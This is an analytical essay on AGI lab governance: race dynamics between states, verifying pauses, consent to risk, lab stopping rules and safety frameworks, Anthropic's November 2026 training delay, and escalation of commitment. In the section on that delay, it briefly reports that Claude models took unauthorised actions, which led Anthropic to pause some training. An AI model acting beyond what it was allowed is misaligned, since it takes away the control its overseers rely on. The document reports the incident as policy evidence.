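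The agreement the leading American companies signed does not verify this kind of restraint. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that six companies made voluntary safety commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026. Gan points out that the accord provides for audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed, so each lab still has as much to gain from racing.

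Verification between states may also get harder over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause during which both countries keep adding computing power, so a country that cheats can advance faster the later it starts. In its example, a rival needs 12 months to catch the paused leader at the start of the pause, but less than 6 after two years. The agreement stays worthwhile for about 19 months, or about 32 if monitoring costs half as much. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement is never worthwhile. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) adds that accurate information can be dangerous near the end of a race, because a country that learns it is about to lose may rush out an unsafe system. It proposes sharing the prize as a remedy.

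### Competition between states

Some accounts make a race between states look inevitable because they leave out the losses from a catastrophe that would hurt both sides. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a state's security as its own AI capability minus a positive multiple of its rival's, so any state that pauses alone becomes less secure by definition. The formula omits losses from a shared catastrophe, so it cannot show that racing is worth the risk.

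*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) includes that loss and assumes that racing has a 15% chance of causing catastrophe. If the loss is small compared with the value of winning, both states race, especially when neither is ahead. If it is somewhat larger, each prefers to pause as long as the other does. If it is large enough, each does better to pause even if the other races. Each state's choice depends on what its government believes about the danger, so it could change even if the technology stayed the same.

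Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute's warning that a unilateral halt would "hand an enormous advantage to China". This is a serious objection to a long halt but a weaker one to a short halt, since the leader that pauses in Gan's example starts six months ahead and keeps its lead for a year.

### What would count against the race argument

"Someone will build it eventually" has no deadline, so no observation can refute it, but it can still affect policy. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of US Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses frequently described AI development as unavoidable. Senator Richard Blumenthal thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, but dismissed a pause, saying "I don't think it's going to happen."

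The argument justifies a particular lab's decision only if three further claims are true: a rival is likely to build AGI about as soon if this lab stops, the rival is less careful, and the lab's own work does not speed the rival up. Evidence could count against each claim.

Researchers could measure how much followers learn from leaders. In Gan's model, a country six months behind gets about 81% of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader. That figure comes from the model's assumptions, but if the measured share were similar, the leader could not say that its rival would have arrived just as soon without it. Researchers could also check whether rivals slow down when a lab delays a model for safety reasons.

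The evidence about China is mixed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found in 2025 that neither China's public rhetoric nor its known investments showed it racing to AGI. They warn that if the United States races to beat China, it could provoke China to race too. The American Enterprise Institute, however, points to Alibaba, a Chinese company that announced a plan to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

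Several labs can each believe that all their rivals are less careful, but at most one can be right. Outside auditors could publish comparable results for all of them. If a lab justified its work by saying its rivals were less careful, and the audits then found it less careful than they were, it would lose its main reason for continuing.

### The leaders' estimates and the question of consent

Some lab leaders think the chance of disaster is high. According to the summary published with the Bloomberg transcript, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Amodei reaffirmed in June 2026 that he saw a 10–25% chance of civilisational collapse, and said Anthropic's actions lower it more than they raise it. In 2024 Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, put the chance that AI ends humanity at about 10 or 20%. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has declined to give a number but has called the risk non-negligible.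 Altman told senators his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

Amodei's range is well above the 4.9% risk that Jones's planner would accept for faster growth at a γ of 2, but below the 29% the planner would accept if AI also halved mortality. At Amodei's odds, the case for going ahead depends much more on longer lives than on greater wealth. The comparison is rough, because a collapse might not kill everyone and his estimate covers the whole industry, not just Anthropic.

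Most people exposed to this risk have had no say in it, unlike a patient who can refuse surgery. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, found in polling that 64% of Americans opposed developing it until it was demonstrably safe and controllable. In an online discussion of Bostrom's *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a critic objected that his calculation leaves out what people want. Bostrom replied that he regards existing people's life expectancy as one part of a more complex view, not the whole answer.

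Requiring each person's consent is too strict, since nobody could build an airport if everyone under a flight path had a veto. Elected governments usually decide such cases by limiting the risk and making the operator pay for damage. A lab could meet that standard by publishing its risk estimate and accepting a limit set by a legislature, but not by relying on its own conviction that the benefits are worth the danger.

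Waiting also affects people who have not agreed to it. Someone with a terminal illness might accept a 10% risk for a chance of a cure, and a pause would take that chance away. This is a serious reply, because the deaths during a delay are irreversible. But extinction would leave nobody to reconsider the decision, while a society that waits can still change its mind unless the pause becomes a permanent ban, which Bostrom fears.

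Competition between states also makes consent difficult. Americans could vote to stop and still be exposed to a system built in China, whose citizens never voted on it either. Consent would then require an international agreement to slow AI. Hiscott and Hendrycks describe a public campaign, Team Human, that demands one.

### Other uses of the talent, capital and electricity

Even a programme that harms nobody uses resources. The four largest technology companies plan to spend $730 billion in 2026, roughly fifteen times the yearly budget of the US National Institutes of Health. The labs also employ many researchers who could work on batteries or vaccines, and their data centres compete with homes and factories for electricity. President Trump has backed rapid expansion of data centres despite concerns in nearby communities, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety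 pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

Defenders reply that most of the money would never have gone to vaccines, and they are largely right. The loss depends on what people would actually have done with the money otherwise, and Google or Meta might have bought back shares or built more advertising software. But the sums are so large that even a small share matters. If only 5% of the $730 billion would otherwise have paid for medical research, the loss is about $36 billion a year, or three-quarters of the Institutes' budget.

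The reply is less convincing for electricity and talent. Shareholders who receive money from a buy-back can invest it elsewhere, but electricity used by one customer is unavailable to others, and new power stations take years to build. Some of the engineers would have gone into finance or advertising, but others left university research to join the labs.

It fails completely for resources that a lab already controls. In the scenario behind Gan's model, a lab at full speed uses half its computing power to make its models more capable and 5% to make them safer. The lab could move chips between the two whenever it chose.

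## What would make a lab stop or change course

A lab's leaders can change methods or stop whenever they choose. Outsiders can count on this only if the leaders have stated a stopping rule, which is a condition set in advance under which a project will end or change.

### What a usable rule contains

A usable rule for stopping or changing course has five parts: an observable result, a threshold, a date, a decision-maker and a consequence. For example, a gambler could give a friend her bank card and ask him to take her home at midnight if she has lost more than £100. An intention to stop "if it goes badly" is too vague to be such a rule.

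The American defence research agency DARPA has long asked its researchers for something similar. George Heilmeier, an engineer who directed the agency from 1975 to 1977, expected anyone proposing a project to answer a short list of questions, which people now call the Heilmeier Catechism. Slightly shortened, they are:

- What are you trying to do? Explain it without jargon.
- How do people do it today, and what are the limits of that?
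- What is new in your approach, and why should it succeed?
- Who cares, and what difference would success make?
- What are the risks?
- How much will it cost?
- How long will it take?
- What are the mid-term and final exams?

The exams provide an observable result and a threshold, and the question about time provides a date. The list leaves out who decides and what happens if a project fails, because DARPA makes that decision and can refuse the next payment. A company that raises its own money has to specify both itself.

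DARPA's speech programme shows why a target also needs a stated consequence. In 1971 the agency gave several teams five years to build a system that understood connected speech, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and fewer than 10% errors in meaning. In 1976 Harpy, a system from Carnegie Mellon University, managed 1,011 words with about 5% errors, partly by accepting only sentences from a narrow artificial grammar, which the targets allowed. Harpy had clearly met the targets, but nobody had agreed on what would happen if a system did. DARPA then declined to fund the follow-up that the researchers had expected.

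An AGI lab could easily answer the questions about cost and about who cares. It would have more trouble defining the final exam and saying what it is trying to do, since OpenAI's president calls AGI a "spiritual concept". The table illustrates what a complete rule might look like, but no lab has adopted it.

| Part | Sample rule for an imaginary lab |
|---|---|
| Observable | The share of 250 unseen assignments that the lab's best system completes alone. Each is about a week's work from one of 20 occupations, and none has an answer that a program can check. Experienced practitioners grade the results without knowing who did the work. |
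| Threshold | The lab expects 60%. The rule applies if the score is below 50%. |
| Date | 31 December 2028, or the day the lab has spent $100 billion on training, if that is sooner |
| Decision-maker | Three judges whom an outside body appoints and who own no shares in AI companies |
| Consequence | The lab publishes the score, trains no larger model by the same method for two years and moves half its research computing to other methods. It may keep selling its products. |

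The gap between 60% and 50% allows for luck. With 250 assignments, the standard error is about three percentage points. A system whose true success rate is 60% would score below 50% less than once in a thousand tests. A system whose true rate is 40% would score at least 50%, and so avoid triggering the rule, about as rarely.

The sample rule requires the lab to change its method rather than close, because neural networks would have failed any such test in the 1970s, and ending all work on them would have been a mistake. The lab could still evade the rule by calling its next model a new method. To prevent that, the rule would have to describe the method, for example as any neural network that learns mainly by predicting text and then by trial and error on tasks.

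### What the labs have promised

The oldest such promise is in OpenAI's 2018 charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. The charter suggests a typical trigger, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". These terms are specific, but the charter names no outside judge, so OpenAI itself would estimate the rival's chances and decide whether the rival was careful enough to deserve help.

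If OpenAI had believed Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027, and had thought Anthropic both careful and ahead, its charter's clause on assisting a rival would have required it to consider helping its closest competitor. OpenAI went on competing. Even if OpenAI had followed the clause, that would only have changed who built AGI. The clause hardly applies now that Brockman says OpenAI has reached AGI itself, because a company that believes it came first has no rival to assist.

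Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version, 3.4, took effect in July, is more detailed and lists capabilities that call for stronger protection, such as significantly helping people with basic technical training to make biological weapons. The threshold closest to AGI concerns automated research. Anthropic will treat it as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of progress has doubled and AI is plausibly a large part of the reason. Doubling means making two years' normal progress in one, so if a normal year multiplies a model's effective computing power by 9, a doubled year multiplies it by 81.

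GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had committed to pausing if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, though it did not lower any existing protection. It argued that if a careful lab stops alone, the least careful labs set the pace.

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. In the first, it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, and the promise lapses once it no longer believes the lead is significant. In the second, every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match. Neither situation includes a close race against at least one careless rival, which Anthropic rewrote the policy to prepare for. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but that leaves the decision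 to its chief executive and the official responsible for the policy. The board and a separate oversight trust must also approve if the company's argument relies heavily on the risks other labs already pose.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the wording of Anthropic's prospectus, which first warned that the company "may imminently meet" the research threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic amended this to say that it had met the threshold, judging by its rate of progress and the models it expected to build. In an assessment dated a day earlier, it had concluded that Claude Mythos 5.2 itself did not meet the threshold. Anthropic deserves credit for saying so, because it had narrowed the definition in July and could have used the narrower wording to delay the announcement. But meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. It calls for better security, fuller records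 of how the company develops AI, and outside review of its published risk reports.

The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, has a similar design. Staff test whether models have reached critical capability levels, at which they could cause severe harm without extra protection, for instance through cyberattacks or biological weapons. When a model reaches one of these levels, the company reviews the case for its safety before releasing it, and sometimes before using it widely in-house. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, under which OpenAI rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, is also about severe harm.

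All three frameworks contain safety rules, which apply when a system becomes dangerous. A failure rule would apply when evidence shows that the goal is out of reach or the method does not work. A lab could spend money on a failing method for decades without triggering even excellent safety rules, because weak models are seldom dangerous.

### The delay of November 2026

The best recent evidence of how a lab slows down comes from Anthropic. Amodei announced in a November essay that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the paragraph in which he explains that Anthropic wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more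 than a few months apart.

The delay required real sacrifices. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees off the teams that make its models more capable. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) adds that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later ones. These decisions count against the view that a lab under commercial pressure will never slow down voluntarily, although Anthropic announced them less than two weeks after its stock-market debut, when new shareholders had already paid for their shares.

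The delay is incomplete as a stopping rule because Amodei did not name a test that the security or alignment work must pass before training starts. He gave only a date and said that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary. Anthropic had come closer to a complete rule in the summer, when it paused some training after Claude models took unauthorised actions. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that reassigned teams had to meet security "exit criteria" before returning to their usual work. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that such measures were a good first step, but that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

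Verification is hard because a pause can look like an ordinary gap between projects. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished a round of pretraining and moved its computers to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Amodei (2026) proposed a better safeguard in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where he promised outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. The evaluators could check whether the machines were idle or busy with something else.

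In the same essay, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. The six-week delay is much shorter than that. He also said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic intends to publish a policy on the speed of development, which would come out at about the time the delayed training begins. If the policy contains thresholds, outsiders will be able to compare them with what the company does.

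Amodei still considers a full stop undesirable, partly because he thinks Anthropic's example leads other labs to improve safety in a "race to the top". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that rivals copy some of Anthropic's precautions but also race harder towards superintelligence because Anthropic is racing. Which effect is larger is an empirical question, and Amodei's evidence is mostly about the precautions. He reports that other companies became interested in a safety practice after job candidates gave it as their reason for choosing Anthropic.

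### The missing rule for failure

No lab names a result in these documents that would lead it to conclude that AGI is out of reach or that its method has failed, and no leading lab appears to have published such a criterion elsewhere. The closest is a remark in Amodei's November essay, where he says he believes AI can be built safely and adds, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He does not say what evidence would change his mind, and the remark is again about danger.

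Labs do abandon methods without a published rule for when to do so. In 2019, OpenAI's robotics team trained a robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube. By 2021 the company had closed the team, and its co-founder Wojciech Zaremba explained that robotics lacked the large supply of data that other approaches to AGI had. This was a sensible response to evidence, and it shows that people inside a lab can recognise failure in one line of work. However, outsiders could not have used anything OpenAI had published to predict the decision, or to object if the company had kept the team.

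Labs can write precise goals. In February 2026 Anthropic aimed to become at least as good at finding ways round its chemical and biological weapons filters as all the participants in its public bug-hunting programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives the target date of 1 January 2027, the method of comparison and the company's "moderate confidence" of success. Anthropic declared the goal met on 6 October. A failure rule for AGI could use the same format, with the addition of an outside judge and a consequence for missing the target. OpenAI's dated goals for automated research also lack both.

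A lab whose models keep improving gives up very little by adopting a failure rule, though a defender could say it has no use for one. If its leaders are 95% sure that their system will pass a test in 2028, they accept only a 5% chance of having to change course. A lab that waits until its results are poor will face a much higher chance of having to change course under the same rule, and will have more reason to choose an easy test.

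### Rival methods as a hedge

The field can change course even if no single lab does, provided that different labs back different methods. Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, after leaving OpenAI, to build a safe superintelligence and sell nothing before then. By April 2025 the company had raised about $3 billion. In November 2025, Sutskever told Patel that AI was leaving an "age of scaling" and returning to an age of research, because models still generalise far worse than people do. Yann LeCun left Meta and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence, which raised about $1 billion in March 2026. It works on world models, which learn from video and other sensor data to predict, in abstract form, what will happen next in their surroundings.

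The value of such a hedge depends on whether the methods would fail together. Suppose the main method has a 30% chance of reaching AGI. If ten labs use it and its failure would sink them all, their combined chance is still about 30%. One more lab with an unrelated method and a 10% chance raises the total to

1 − 0.7 × 0.9 = 37%

LeCun's method differs only partly from OpenAI's, because both use neural networks. If neural networks themselves were the obstacle, his company and OpenAI would both fail. Safe Superintelligence has disclosed too little about its work for outsiders to judge how different its method is.

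The hedge is also small. The two companies had raised $4 billion, about 0.5 per cent of what the four largest technology companies plan to spend in 2026, though much of that spending would make sense without AGI. A small sum can keep research on an idea going, as it did for neural networks when they were out of favour, but it would not be enough to test whether the idea works at the scale of today's language models.

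Safe Superintelligence and LeCun's company need rules for what counts as failure at least as much as their larger rivals do. Safe Superintelligence has no customers who could leave if its models disappoint them, as OpenAI's can. LeCun expects world models to succeed where language models fall short, so he could quite easily name a set of physical tasks and a date by which his systems should do them better than the best language model.

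### Vagueness as a source of money

Several critics have a simpler explanation for the missing rules. They think labs keep the goal open-ended because this brings in money and influence, but they disagree about how.

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) distinguishes ordinary hype, in which excitement over inflated promises soon gives way to disappointment, from "deep hype", which lasts longer. Deep hype promises to transform civilisation at some undefined time, so nobody can check the promise now. A vague purpose also makes it easier to recover from setbacks. Supporters of a general technology can rename it or find it a new use, whereas the developers of something as specific as insulin have little room to do so. Venture capital helps sustain deep hype. Its investors fund companies that have no profits yet, so they need a persuasive story about a distant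 future, and their money then makes the story more believable to others.

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, emphasises that if AGI will solve every problem, spending on AGI comes before spending on any particular problem. Its example is Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, who argued for more data centres despite their effect on the climate because he thought AGI had the best chance of solving climate change. Talk of AGI as inevitable also gives governments an excuse to do nothing about present systems and favours the few companies that already own the data and computers needed for scaling.

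In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) focus mainly on accountability. They argue that companies define AGI in whatever way suits their business, and that the term inspires the awe that "AI" no longer does after overuse. They say this lets executives collect private and public money without answering for what their products do now. They also link the promise of AGI to a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI that the House of Representatives passed in 2025. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1, so the promise was less persuasive to politicians than Hanna and Bender feared.

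These accounts fit some of the facts well, including a contract that defined AGI by profit and a company president who leaves the threshold for AGI to each user. But they disagree about timing. Belsunces Gonçalves says that the promises are safe because they lie in an undefined future, while the AI Now Institute says that companies constantly place AGI months or weeks away. Predictions of a near date can prove wrong, and several have. If critics count near dates as manufactured urgency and distant ones as deep hype, no forecast a lab could make would count against the critics' view.

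To test the theory of deep hype, researchers could collect funding rounds for AI companies with similar revenue, have people who do not know the amounts raised rate how vague each company's promises were, and see whether the companies with vaguer promises raised more. Belsunces Gonçalves's analysis rests on selected statements by AGI's promoters, which can show that vague promises exist but not how much money they attract. Anthropic's listing is hard to explain with any simple version of the theory, because its revenue had grown twelvefold in a year and would have drawn investors without a vague promise.

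The AI Now Institute also claims that AI cannot create and can only recombine what people have made. The theorems of 2026 count heavily against this. If a new proof doesn't count as creation because it recombines old ideas, then human mathematicians do not create either.

### Outside tests and the question of motive

Defenders of the labs reply that customers and investors already impose the discipline critics want. They are partly right. OpenAI's revenue stopped growing in the autumn after customers received GPT-6.2 coolly, and this was clear however one defined AGI. A stock-market listing adds legal pressure, because American investors can sue over false or misleading statements in a prospectus. The clearest public statement that Anthropic had met its research threshold appeared in a prospectus.

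Customers judge whether a product is worth its price, and a lab can keep satisfying them indefinitely without getting closer to AGI. Investors judge whether they will make a profit. According to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), more than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, signed a statement about the risks Anthropic was taking, published the day before its shares began trading. Investors still valued the company at $1.5 trillion, and they had no reason to subtract losses that would fall on other people.

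Another reply is that a motive does not show a claim to be false. A drug company profits if doctors believe its drug works, and the drug may still work. But the motive makes the company's own claim weaker evidence. If a lab would announce that AGI was near with probability 0.9 when it was true and also with probability 0.9 when it was false, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 1, so the announcement is no evidence either way. Drug regulators deal with this problem by requiring trials, not by judging the company's sincerity. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a similar argument about Amodei. Karpf agrees that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, and for that reason opposes letting the industry police itself.

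Critics have motives too. Hanna and Bender's article ends by recommending their own book on the subject, though that doesn't affect whether they are right.

### Persistence and escalation

Research on other organisations gives some reason to doubt that a lab's leaders would stop if the results turned bad. In 1976 the psychologist Barry Staw asked business students to play an executive dividing research money between two parts of a company. Some students chose which part to fund first and then learned that it had done badly. Given another $20 million to divide, they put about $13 million into the part they had chosen. Students who had not made the first choice, or whose choice had done well, gave the part funded first less than $10 million. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment, and it seems to come partly from a wish to prove the original decision right.

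Having already spent money on a project similarly makes people more willing to continue it. In 1985 Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer asked people whether to spend the last tenth of a $10 million budget on an aeroplane after a competitor had brought out a better one. About 85% said yes. Only 17% said yes to spending the same $1 million when no money had been spent yet.

Past spending should not affect the decision, because the company cannot recover it by going on. A project is worth continuing if

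p × V > r

where p is the probability of success, V is the value of success and r is the cost that remains. This can favour finishing a project that nobody should have started. If a lab has spent 90, needs another 10 and has a 20% chance of earning 60, going on is worth 12 − 10 = 2, although the whole project was a bad bet at a cost of 100. Large past spending followed by more spending is therefore not enough to show escalation. An outsider would have to look for other signs.

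| Sign | Justified persistence | Escalation |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of the remaining work | Shrinks as the lab spends | Stays the same or grows, as it did for Cyc |
| Reason for continuing | What the next stage should bring | What the lab has already spent or promised |
| Response to a failed prediction | A new prediction that could also fail | An explanation and nothing more |
| Decision-maker | Includes people who did not choose the project | Only those who did |

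On the third sign, the leading labs look more like cases of justified persistence, because their change of training methods in 2024 led to predictions about mathematics that came true. They do worse on the last sign, because the people who decide whether to continue are often the founders. DARPA reduces this problem by limiting its programme managers' terms, usually to three to five years, so that someone else soon inherits each project. But escalation is a response to bad news, and the leading labs have had too little of it to show how they would react. Even after bad news, by Lakatos's standard, a lab could rationally persist as long as it kept its record public.

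Long contracts for computing power, such as Anthropic's, make a lab's decision to continue harder to interpret. Once a lab has to pay for the computers whether or not it uses them, r for another training run is close to zero, because stopping would save almost nothing. Even a tiny chance of success would then justify the run. The lab's leaders would be calculating correctly, but to outsiders they would look just like people who could not admit a mistake. A stopping rule can save money only if the lab applies it before signing the next contract.
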